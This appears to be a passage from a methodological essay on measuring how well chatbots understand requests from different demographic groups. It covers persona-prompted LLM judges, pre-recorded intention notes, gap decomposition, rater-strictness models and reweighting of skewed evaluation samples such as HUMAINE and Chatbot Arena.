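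The choice of raters can matter even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict their judgment. Suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group mark an answer as having understood the request. Always guessing "understood" is right 55% of the time. Knowing a rater's group doesn't improve on this, because no other guess does better for either group. Yet the groups differ by ten percentage points, and leaving one out would change the overall result from 55% to either 50% or 60%.

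The study also has limits that matter here. All the raters were in the United States, and they judged how a text came across rather than whether a reply answered somebody's question. Language wasn't one of the four characteristics, though someone who speaks Malayalam will surely judge a Malayalam answer better than someone who doesn't, whatever their age or education.

### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

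If a team has no older raters or no Black raters, it could describe such a person to an LLM judge and ask it to rate answers from that point of view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models. It used 43,402 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness by 971 people, taken from a larger set that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled.

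They compared the full spread of ratings because two groups can react differently and still have the same average. In one example, four men and four women rated an angry comment about abortion laws on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The averages are identical, but the women's ratings varied more.

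Each model produces a probability for each of the five points. If *P*_k is the probability the model gives to points 1 to *k*, and *Q*_k is the share of the real group's ratings at those points, the similarity score is

*s* = 1 − (|*P*_1 − *Q*_1| + |*P*_2 − *Q*_2| + |*P*_3 − *Q*_3| + |*P*_4 − *Q*_4|) / 4.

A score of 1 means a perfect match. For the comment about abortion laws, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.91 when asked to answer as a man and 0.67 as a woman. When answering as a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all", whereas half of the real women found the comment at least somewhat offensive.

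When given no description of a rater, the models trained to follow instructions matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than less educated ones. They matched men and women about equally well. The average difference between white and Black raters was 0.047, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale.

Adding a description barely changed the average match for these models, but the match improved for white raters and men and worsened for women, Asian raters and especially Black raters. The drop was largest on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women. The table shows how the offensiveness ratings themselves changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

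| Group | How the group's average differed from all raters' | How the description changed the models' average |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the descriptions trigger stereotypes. The result for women supports this, because the models rated comments as noticeably more offensive when asked to answer as a woman, although real women's ratings were close to the average. The result for Black raters is less clear, because they did find the comments more offensive than others did, and the models' ratings moved in the right direction, though too far. The same change would have brought a model that started at the overall human average closer to Black raters' ratings, from 0.052 too low to 0.028 too high. The match got worse instead, which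 suggests that the models had already rated the comments as too offensive before they were given a description.

Researchers might be able to correct a general bias like that by adjusting a model so that its average rating matches people's. They could then test whether a description helps. Until this approach works, a description could easily make a simulated panel less like the group it is supposed to represent. These models had 4 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Within that range, larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from descriptions than smaller ones did.

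Simulation has a more basic problem as a way to judge whether a system understood a request, because even a model that reproduced a group's ratings perfectly couldn't be used to determine what one member had meant. A description such as "a woman in Delhi, aged 35, with a college degree" doesn't show whether she wanted a helpline or a court order.

Simulation looks more promising for extending the ratings of people a team has already recruited, since Orlikowski and colleagues could predict familiar raters fairly well. For example, ten people over 65 could each rate 200 answers. A model could learn from 150 of each person's ratings and predict the other 50, which would show whether its predictions were good enough to use on further answers. The result would still reflect only ten people's views, so it can't replace recruiting more people.

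### Recording the intention before the answer

A more direct way to measure understanding is to ask authors what they mean before they see any answer. The author writes the request as they normally would, then adds a private note about what they want. Writing the note first would probably make the request clearer than usual. The woman's note might read, "I want to be safer at home. I don't want to go to the police or a court." People who find writing difficult could record the note instead, as Samiksha's raters did with their explanations.

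The system receives only the request. After reading the answer, the author rereads the note and marks whether the system understood the intention fully, partly or not at all. Separate questions cover whether the answer was useful and whether the author liked it, and an expert checks the facts. If the system understood the woman but gave the wrong helpline number, its answer would pass on understanding and fail on correctness.

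Writing the note in advance makes it harder for people to change their minds without noticing, since a fluent answer to a slightly different question can easily seem like what they wanted to know all along. An author might still judge the answer too generously, or too harshly because of its tone, so a second person should also compare it with the note. An LLM judge could make the same comparison, and its agreement with the authors would show whether it could take over some of the judging.

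Having some outsiders judge without the note would show how much outsiders miss without it. Suppose outsiders who see only the request judge that a system understood 178 of 200 requests, and outsiders who also see the note judge that it understood 162. If the second figure is right, the first group accepted at least 16 misreadings.

A reply that asks a question needs to be judged differently. A system that asks the woman whether she would consider a court order has recognised that her request is ambiguous, as the Indian health organisations wanted chatbots to do. The author could answer the question and judge the next reply, and the test could record that understanding took an extra turn.

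The note won't always settle whether a request was understood, because people don't always know what they want and tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. The method also works best with requests that people need answered. Some of Samiksha's queries were probably about imaginary situations, and the people who wrote them may have had no definite intention to record. PRISM's participants and visitors to Chatbot Arena already judge answers to their own requests, so those projects would only have to add the note and a question about it.

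## Why groups' scores on their own prompts cannot be compared directly

Suppose people from two groups, A and B, write their own requests to a chatbot and mark whether it understood them. A's members say it understood 84% of their requests, and B's members say 64%. B's members may ask about subjects that the chatbot handles badly, the chatbot may understand them less well on the same subjects, or they may be stricter judges. All of these could be true at once, and the two scores don't show how much each contributes to the 20-point gap.

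People differ in what they ask chatbots. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States about how they use chatbots, and many also supplied past prompts, for a total of 6,482. People who placed themselves in a lower social class used chatbots more for general-knowledge questions, brainstorming and conversation, while those who placed themselves higher used them more for writing, coding and data analysis. Prompts averaged 27 words in the lowest class and 18 in the highest. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that people in higher classes have wider vocabularies and so need fewer words, but their measures of vocabulary showed no significant difference. They compared lengths without holding the task fixed, so the different tasks could explain the gap just as well.

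### Splitting a 20-point gap

In a hypothetical case, the two groups ask about only two subjects.

| | Share of A's requests | Understood for A | Share of B's requests | Understood for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 80% | 90% | 30% | 85% |
| Benefits claims | 20% | 60% | 70% | 55% |
| All requests | 100% | 84% | 100% | 64% |

To split the gap, imagine that B's members kept their own subjects but the system understood them as well as it understands A's. B's total would be

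0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%.

The drop from 84% to 69% comes only from the change in subjects, so the composition effect is 15 points. The remaining drop to B's actual 64% comes from the system understanding people in B less often on the same subjects, so the within-topic effect is 5 points.

For any number of topics, let *p* be a topic's share of a group's requests and *r* the rate at which the system understands that group on that topic. The gap is then

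Σ (*p*_At − *p*_Bt) *r*_At + Σ *p*_Bt (*r*_At − *r*_Bt),

where Σ means adding up over all topics *t*. The first sum is the composition effect and the second is the within-topic effect.

This method is called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions in 1973, which researchers often use to study wage gaps. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both methods to job data and notes that they give nearly the same composition effect if the regression has a separate term for every category in Kitagawa's table. Researchers can therefore analyze a test with a dozen topics in a spreadsheet, without running a regression.

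Published splits of this kind for groups of chatbot users are hard to find. The nearest may be *Content vs. Form* (2026), which divides the gap in essay scores between richer and poorer students into a part due to content and a part due to writing style. Its method would be fairly easy to apply to requests, but a request, unlike an essay, can have a private intention that a reader could miss.

### The choice of reference group

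The formula uses A's rates to measure the effect of B's different mix of subjects. It could instead use B's rates for this effect and A's mix of subjects for the within-topic effect. The choice makes no difference in the example, because B is 5 points behind on both subjects. But if the system understood only 45% of B's benefits requests, the total gap would be 27 points. Using A's rates, 15 of those points would come from composition and 12 from differences within topics. Using B's rates, the split would be 20 and 7.

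The two versions can even give effects in opposite directions. Suppose the system understands 60% of benefits requests from either group but only 50% of B's recipe requests, because B's members cook dishes that were rare in its training data. The gap between the groups' scores is again 27 points. B's mix of subjects lowers its score by 15 points if we use A's rates of understanding, but raises it by 5 points if we use B's own. It raises the score at B's rates because B asks mostly about benefits, and the system understands B's benefits requests better than its recipe requests.

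*Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal like this in hospital data. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men died 3.5 percentage points more often than women. Using women's death rates for a given condition, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality, but using men's rates they subtracted 0.7 points, though chance could explain the second figure. Across 139 subsets of the patients, at least one part of the split changed sign between the two versions in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pre-trained model. Most of these reversals were not statistically significant, but a more powerful model doesn't solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions, which takes no extra work.

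### What counts as the same topic

The split also depends on how narrow the topics are. Suppose the system understands 65% of questions about filling in a benefits form and 50% of questions about appealing a decision, whoever asks them. Two-thirds of A's benefits requests concern forms, and two-thirds of B's concern appeals. This difference in mix alone produces the 60% for A and 55% for B in the table. If forms and appeals are treated as separate topics, the within-topic effect falls from 5 points to 1.5, and the composition effect rises from 15 to 18.5.

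Finer topics aren't always better, however. If a program sorted requests by their words, it might put "iron without meat" and "iron without non-veg" in separate topics. Any misreading of "non-veg" would then count as a composition effect, and the test would miss it. People should sort requests by what their writers meant, ideally using notes the writers made in advance. With very broad categories, differences in what groups ask about can look like differences in how well they are understood. PRISM has this weakness, since Kirk and colleagues control for topic by balancing three very broad types of conversation: open ones, ones about the participant's values and ones about something controversial.

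### Two correct answers

Suppose researchers write a test with equal numbers of questions about recipes and benefits, and put each question in both A's wording and B's. If the rates in the table hold, the system scores 75% for A and 70% for B. The gap is 5 points on this test, compared with 20 points on the groups' own requests.

Both figures are correct. The chatbot scores 20 points lower for B's members than for A's when each group uses it for its own purposes, and 5 points lower when both ask the same thing. A charity deciding whether to recommend the chatbot to B's members should use the 20-point gap, while an engineer who wants to know whether the way B's members write causes trouble should use the 5-point gap.

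A difference in subjects can also hide unequal treatment. If the groups swapped subjects, so that A asked mostly about benefits and B mostly about recipes, A's total would be 69% and B's 79%. B would appear better served, even though the system understood B's members less often on both subjects.

### Does adjusting for topic hide a harm?

The system may be weak on benefits claims because its developers paid little attention to the people who file them. If they collected most of their test requests from people like A's members, they would have noticed failures on recipes much sooner than failures on benefits claims. Reporting only the 5 points and dismissing the other 15 as a difference in what people ask would leave out this possible cause.

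This objection is right about the dismissal, but the split can still be useful. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) examines when a split like this can be read as the effect of an intervention that changes the explanatory variables. Here, the composition effect would correspond to changing what people ask, which wouldn't help someone with a benefits problem, so the useful interventions are changes to the system. If developers brought B's rates up to A's on both subjects, the gap would fall from 20 points to 15. If they raised the rate on benefits claims by 20 points for everyone, B would gain 14 points overall and A only 4, so the gap would fall to 10. The better way to help B could therefore be to improve the system on a subject where the two groups' rates are already similar.

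The 15 points don't prove neglect either. Benefits rules vary from place to place, and people asking about them may leave out details that matter. A benefits adviser could read the same requests and record what each person wanted. If the adviser understood 95% of them, it would be hard to blame the subject for the system's 60% for A and 55% for B. If the adviser understood only 65%, most of the difficulty would come from the requests.

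In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor of outcomes such as illness will usually perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ, so unequal performance alone doesn't establish a fault in the model. They recommend adding weighted comparisons and stating the causal assumptions openly, but warn that both the raw and adjusted comparisons can fail if the data aren't representative. This could easily happen with chatbots. If B's members gave up asking about recipes after bad answers, their 30% share would partly result from the system's failures, and adjusting for it would remove some of the harm from the figures.

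### Strict and lenient raters

The 5-point within-topic effect may come entirely from how people rate answers, rather than from how well the system understands them. Suppose the system understands 60% of benefits requests from both groups. A's members mark all of these requests as understood, but B's members reject one in 12 of the answers because of a cold tone or a missing detail, so B's recorded rate is 55%. If the system understands 90% of recipe requests and B's members reject one in 18 of those answers, B's recorded rate for recipes is 85%.

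Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this, since a strict rater still has to pick one. But it also rules out comparing groups, because the votes show which system each group prefers, not whether the better system understands B as often as it understands A. Scores on a scale keep that information but also depend on how strict each rater is, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that scores on their sliding scale are harder to compare between people.

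If people rate only the answers to their own requests, two explanations fit a low score for group B equally well: the system misunderstands B's members, or they are strict raters. Collecting more ratings of this kind would make the score more precise but could not separate the two explanations.

### Having each group rate the other's requests

A crossed design avoids this problem by having people from both groups rate answers to both groups' requests. The table shows possible results for benefits claims under three explanations. Under all three, the scores are 60% and 55% when people rate only answers to their own group's requests.

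| Requests and raters | The system understands B less | B's raters are stricter | Only B's raters notice B's misread requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's requests, A's raters | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's requests, B's raters | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| B's requests, A's raters | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| B's requests, B's raters | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The last column shows why not every difference between raters should be treated as bias and removed. B's raters are no stricter than A's about A's requests. They give lower marks than A's raters only on B's requests, probably because they can see that an answer missed the point. Correcting for this apparent strictness would remove the best evidence of a misunderstanding. Giving all raters the author's private note should help to test this explanation, because A's raters could then notice the same failures.

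Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) used the rating half of this design in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, a study of 1,340 chatbot conversations, each with 60 to 104 raters. In one, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 25 white raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Everyone read the same text, so the difference must come from the raters. It is hard to put down to strictness alone, since some people may recognise a reference to racist murder more readily than others.

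*GRASP* (2023) describes a set of 350 of these conversations, DICES-350, in which every rater judged every conversation. The organisers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. The 104 raters each answered 16 questions per conversation, giving 582,400 answers. Even at one minute per conversation, this would take about 600 hours. However, the people who wrote the prompts were trying to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies, and the design didn't compare groups of prompt writers.

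A cheaper design gives participants prompts that only partly overlap. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries 20 prompts each from a common set of 60, translated where necessary, and asked them to choose the answer they preferred. The same project's larger collection contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared sets of answers. Sharing prompts removes differences in subject between countries. But participants were choosing what they preferred, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied the answers by values such as religious tradition, so a difference between countries reveals little about who was misunderstood.

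### Matching requests and rewording intentions

Matching requests by topic requires no new participants. With 1,000 requests from each group in the example, A has 200 about benefits and B has 300 about recipes, so one-to-one matching can keep at most 500 from each group. If every request came from a different person, the 95% confidence interval around the 5-point difference would then run from about 0 to 10 points. Weighting the topics equally instead keeps all the data and narrows the interval slightly. Neither method can compare the groups on a subject that only one of them asks about, and the system may well be weakest on such subjects.

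Another remedy is to have both groups express the same intentions. Researchers could take 100 private notes from each group and have one person from A and one from B write a request for each note, without seeing the original request. One rater from each group would then judge every answer against the note. This would take a modest 400 requests and 800 ratings, and it would hold the subject constant and separate the effect of who wrote the request from the effect of who rated the answer. Both versions would be written from the note, unlike in ReDial, where speakers reworded existing standard text.

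Requests written this way are less realistic. Someone who has never claimed benefits will probably write a tidy question about them, without the half-explained history that a real claimant might include. Writers will also pick up some of the note's wording, though a spoken description or a picture of the situation could reduce this. And the design doesn't measure how often either group needs to ask such questions, so it can't replace the groups' own requests as a measure of how well a system serves them.

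### Models with author and rater effects

Where ratings overlap only in part, a statistical model can estimate how strict each rater is. In a simple version for yes-or-no ratings, the chance of a "yes" depends only on the difference between the answer's quality and the rater's strictness. Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the same formula, with the strengths of two competing systems in place of quality and strictness. The full version, usually called the many-facet Rasch model, also handles scales with several points and criteria of unequal difficulty.

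Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied it to 15 people's ratings of news summaries. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest raw average. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had been scored by unusually harsh raters. The new ranking is less certain than it looks, because the researchers had to fit the statistical model separately for each system after they could not estimate a version that covered all the systems together. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair.

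The method needs raters to overlap in the answers they judge. If B's raters judge only B's answers, the method can't separate the quality of the answers from the severity of the raters, because raising both by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend several ratings per answer and links between raters. An author-only test could gain those links by sending some of its answers to raters from both groups.

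Most such models also assume that a rater is equally strict towards everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) identifies as a possible weakness. A model that compares groups needs an extra term for each combination of author group and rater group. Otherwise it can't represent cases where only B's raters notice that the system has misread B's requests.

LLM judges have rater effects too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from people in severity and in how much the targeted group affected their ratings. Replacing human raters with one LLM judge would give every group the same rater, but that judge might still rate one group's texts more harshly.

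*DEPART* (2026) comes close to the method needed to compare author groups. It treats each score on a multilingual test as the sum of a benchmark effect, a language effect, a model effect and noise, and uses the spread of the language effects to measure the gap between languages. Researchers could adapt this method by replacing languages with author groups and adding a term for the rater.

### Requests that behave differently across groups

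School examiners have long checked for questions that one group gets wrong more often than other pupils of equal overall ability. Checking for this pattern, called differential item functioning, could help find the particular expressions that a system misreads.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied item response theory to language models. The test-takers were just over 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the groups were the language versions of two translated tests, MGSM and Global MMLU. For each language, the researchers aligned the difficulty scale with the English one, using the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then checked the rest of the questions for any remaining shift in difficulty. If a translated test is 0.4 units harder overall and one question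 is 1.5 units harder, that question has an unexplained shift of 1.1 units.

About 48% of the items in MGSM and 32% of those in Global MMLU were flagged. A flag could mean that the models understood the language poorly on that item, or that the translation is wrong, as in the Icelandic question that translated the country Turkey as the bird. Someone who speaks the language has to check the item to find out which.

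Published uses with groups of authors or raters are hard to find, but the method would suit a test in which both groups word the same requests. If group B's wording lowered the success rate by two points on average but by 40 points wherever "non-veg" appeared, those requests would stand out. The method needs many test-takers, though, and a team testing five chatbots has too few. It also can't be used on prompts that only one group wrote, because there is nothing to compare them with.

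The search for odd requests also misses any disadvantage that is the same on every request, because lining up the two scales first removes any general difference between the groups. If group B's wording made every request equally harder to understand, no request would be flagged.

A flag isn't proof of unfairness either. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict these differences from the text of 42,180 school-test questions. Many of the words linked to a difference came from minor parts of the syllabus the test was meant to cover. Examiners sometimes delete flagged questions to make an exam fairer to pupils. In a test of chatbots, deleting a flagged request could remove one the system had misread and make the system look fairer, so the team should first ask someone from the group what the request means.

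## How a skewed sample changes the headline score

The groups that supply the most prompts have the most influence on a headline score. If *w*_g is group *g*'s share of the test and *s*_g is again the share of its requests that the system understands, the headline score is

Σ *w*_g *s*_g,

adding over all groups. If *p*_g is the group's share of the target population, the score for that population is Σ *p*_g *s*_g. The error from the skewed sample is the difference between them:

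Σ (*w*_g − *p*_g) *s*_g.

With only two groups, A and B, this simplifies to

(*w*_A − *p*_A) (*s*_A − *s*_B).

The error disappears if the test has the right mix of groups, or if the system understands both groups equally well. A test made entirely of software engineers' prompts would give the right score for everyone if the system understood everyone as well as it understands engineers, but checking that requires testing other people.

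The population shares also need a definition, because they can count people or requests. Suppose people under 35 are 30% of adults but send 50% of the requests. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot fails should count requests and give this group a weight of 50%. A public service should probably count people and give the group 30%, because people who gave up on the chatbot after bad answers send few requests and would otherwise hardly affect the score.

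### When the order of two systems changes

In a hypothetical test, system X is better for group A and system Y is much better for group B.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's requests understood | 90% | 84% |
| Group B's requests understood | 60% | 80% |
| Headline score with 90% of prompts from A | 87.0% | 83.6% |
| Score for a population that is 60% A and 40% B | 78.0% | 82.4% |

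The test puts X ahead by 3.4 points, but Y is ahead by 4.4 points for the population. The skew adds 9 points to X's score and only 1.2 to Y's, because X's results differ far more between the groups. If *b* is group B's share, the two systems tie when

90 − 30*b* = 84 − 4*b*,

which gives *b* = 6/26, or about 23%. Y is the better choice for any population with a larger share of B than that.

If X had been ahead for both groups, no weighting could have put Y first. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) gives a real example, using results on the exam questions in MMLU. It weighted the subjects equally, by number of questions, and with double weight on 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. Llama 3 70B led Mixtral 8x7B by 9.8 to 10.7 points under all three weightings, and the ranking of the models did not change.

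The Chatbot Arena ranking seems more sensitive to the mix of prompts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% were on prompts about software or AI, and the ranking of models varied between topics. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and visitors still chose a winner in 79% of those cases. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people weight the topics themselves and see how the ranking changes, but only ten people tried it. The tool makes sense for a company that knows what its customers ask about, and is less useful to someone who doesn't know.

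*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranks models separately for each language family, using about 89,000 votes from the same release. The release covers 116 languages, although English dominates the site. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 fell to last place out of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa.

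Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another visitor voted the opposite way on the same two models. This is weak evidence of conflict between groups, because 72% of votes would also cancel if the groups agreed perfectly and each preferred one model to the other by 64% to 36%. Some of the movement in rank is probably chance as well, since they fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, which is too few to rank 52 models reliably. They did compare the language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores were much less spread out. This is the right check if the random groups were just as small.

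### The cost of reweighting

A team that knows the population shares can correct the score by post-stratification. If a test has 900 prompts from A and 100 from B, and the population is 60% A and 40% B, each A prompt gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each B prompt gets a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4.

The corrected score depends heavily on 100 prompts, so it is less precise. Survey statisticians usually estimate the loss with a formula by Leslie Kish, which divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

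1,000² / (900 × 0.67² + 100 × 4²) ≈ 500.

The 1,000 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

If X's and Y's failures are unrelated, X's uncorrected lead of 3.4 points has a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 points, so it looks statistically significant even though Y is the better system. Y's corrected lead of 4.4 points isn't significant, because its margin is about 5.3 points. A reader who trusts only significant results would therefore choose the wrong system. With 600 prompts from A and 400 from B, the margin on Y's lead falls to about 3.4 points, which makes the lead significant. Recruiting the right mix of people is therefore better than correcting for a skewed sample, even when the correction is exact.

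### How HUMAINE recruits and weights its participants

For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 American and British participants compare 28 models, and aimed for similar numbers of people in 22 groups. Six of the groups combine country and age, eight combine country and ethnicity, and eight combine country and political affiliation. One person can belong to a group of each type.

Participants chose any topic and talked to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, using a single text box that sent each message to both. Petrova and colleagues used shared messages because separate conversations would soon diverge and become hard to compare. But if one model misreads a request and the participant writes "no, I meant without meat", the model that understood gets the same correction, which makes no sense after its reply. The conversations therefore show little about how easily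 a person could sort out the misunderstanding with one model alone.

The participants then chose the better model, or a tie, on four qualities and overall. To turn these choices into a ranking, the team gave each model an overall strength and an adjustment for each group. If η is one model's advantage over another for a particular participant, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are

e^η / Z, ν / Z and e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν.

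The number ν sets how common ties are. For two equally matched models, a ν of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time.

The adjustments are partially pooled, which means that the calculation pulls each group's result towards the overall one unless the data show a clear difference. This protects small groups from wild results. The published ranking then uses each model's population-adjusted strength,

θ + (1/√3) Σ *p*_g *u*_g,

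where θ is the overall strength, *u*_g is the adjustment for group *g*, and *p*_g is the group's share of the population for its type. The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of age, ethnicity and politics on the scale of a single one. Petrova and colleagues describe the shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so those shares must come from elsewhere.

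Adding up the adjustments assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a person's preferences whatever their ethnicity or politics. If a model did badly only with older Black participants, the calculation would spread some of that result over all older people and all Black people. The team checked this assumption only indirectly, using tie rates. Combinations of two characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates, beyond what the characteristics explained separately. But some combinations had very few observations, such as the 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK. Modelling all three characteristics together would have left nearly half of the combinations with fewer than 100 observations, so the simpler method is defensible.

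### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranking of the other models depended partly on who judged them.

| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first with Americans aged 18 to 34 and second with Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both countries. A ranking based only on young Americans would therefore have had a different winner.

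Older participants also chose ties more often. The overall tie rate rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, and the rate for task performance rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have less clear expectations of what a chatbot should do. A tie can also mean that both models answered well or both misread the request, and HUMAINE has no separate button for two bad answers. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of all votes were ties, probably because most conversations didn't raise those issues.

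These results measure preference, and misunderstandings may have had little effect on them. GPT-4.1 read the transcripts and judged that 92.6% of the conversations had achieved the participant's purpose. An LLM judge can miss misreadings, but if the figure is even roughly right, most participants were choosing between two models that had both understood them. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a newer example of how much preference can differ from ability. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol for difficult reasoning, but in July 2026 it ranked 38th of 54 models, while the older GPT-5.2 Chat ranked 11th. Participants who disliked the new models often complained that the models' answers were brief.

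In Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), people vote between two models, and votes of this kind can't show whether chatbots serve older people worse than younger people. Each model's score is its expected number of points from one match against every other model, with half a point for a tie, so the 28 scores average 13.5 even in a group that dislikes all the models. In its first release, *HUMAINE* concluded from the disagreement between age groups that models do not serve younger and older users equally well, but the data show only that the two groups prefer different models.

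The 2026 paper's three authors all work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and uses the paper's results in its marketing. On its website, Prolific warns developers that "Your preference data reflects whoever was easiest to recruit" and offers its own demographically selected raters as the remedy. A finding that demographics matter is good for this business, which is a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis. They can do so because the company has released the data. The paper's ranking is out of date because its models are from 2025, although new models have continued to appear on the leaderboard.

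### How much of the movement is noise

Even if all groups had identical preferences, chance would put the models in a slightly different order in each group. Petrova and colleagues don't report how large this effect would be, but their sample sizes allow a rough estimate.

Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Every comparison involves two of the 28 models, so each model appears in about 130 to 190 of a group's comparisons. With 160 comparisons and a tie rate of 10%, the standard error of a model's win share is nearly 4 percentage points. If the models' true win shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, which would put nearly all of them between 30% and 70%, this noise would move a model by about two places in the ranking on average.

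The reported shifts for ethnicity and politics, 1.3 and 1.5 places, are smaller than that. This is possible because partial pooling removes much of the noise, but these shifts could still easily be mostly due to chance. The shift of 2.8 places for age is harder to explain by chance, which should affect all three characteristics by similar amounts because the groups are of similar size. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the calculation pools less where it finds larger differences, so it removes less noise for age.

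Better evidence comes from comparing the two countries. In both, Magistral Medium ranked lower among older participants and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. Two separate samples would be unlikely to agree like this by chance, though the paper may have picked these models because their patterns were so clear. Shuffling the participants' ages at random, refitting the rankings, and repeating this a few hundred times would directly test how much rankings move by chance. If shuffled ages typically moved models by 1.5 places, a bit over half of the reported shift would be noise.

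Ranks also exaggerate small differences when many models are close together. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked 27th and GPT-5.6 Luna 36th, but Terra would beat Luna only 57% of the time. Bhatia says that about 1,100 comparisons per model are enough to place it in a tier but not to determine its exact rank. Within one group, a model in the 2026 paper had only about a seventh as many.

The same problem affects tests with automatic judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) resampled the prompts and judgements behind rankings of ten models. Depending on the judge, six or seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate on Arena-Hard, and two or four were too close on AlpacaEval. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so a more consistent judge would have helped little.

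One remedy is to give each system a range of possible ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two systems as settled only if the confidence interval for the difference between them excludes zero. If four of 28 systems are clearly better than a given one and ten are clearly worse, its rank is between 5th and 18th. A change in a system's rank from one group to another means little if its ranges in the two groups mostly overlap.

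### People and prompts that weights can't replace

Post-stratification can't correct for a group that is missing from the test, because there are no results to reweight. A team can only work out the range of possible scores. Suppose a system understands 85% of requests from the groups in a test, and those groups make up 90% of the population. The true score could be as low as 76.5%, if the system understands none of the missing group's requests, or as high as 86.5%, if it understands them all.

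HUMAINE's results apply at most to adults in the United States and Britain. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes a wider pool that includes people from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, but HUMAINE's 22 groups cover only those two countries. Because participants take part through a website, people who are never online are missing from all 22 groups.

Weights, like quotas, don't make a group's participants typical of it. Suppose that older people are 40% of a population but only 10% of a test, and the system understands 90% of younger people's requests and 85% of older participants' requests. But only a fifth of older people are as used to computers as those participants, and the system understands 65% of the others' requests. The rate for all older people is then

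0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 65 = 69%.

The unweighted test gives a headline score of 89.5%. Reweighting it by age lowers this to 88.0%, but the true figure is 81.6%. Reweighting therefore removes less than a fifth of the error, and the reweighted score may mislead readers more than the original because it is labelled "representative".

Weighting by more characteristics could help if they are the right ones. HUMAINE doesn't weight by education or skill in written English, which probably affect understanding more than party support does. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which selects panels of raters by demographic quotas, warns that quotas are imperfect proxies for people's values. Demographics are also imperfect proxies for how people write, and Orlikowski and colleagues found the same for how people rate texts. Each extra characteristic also divides the sample into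 smaller groups, which makes the corrected score less precise.

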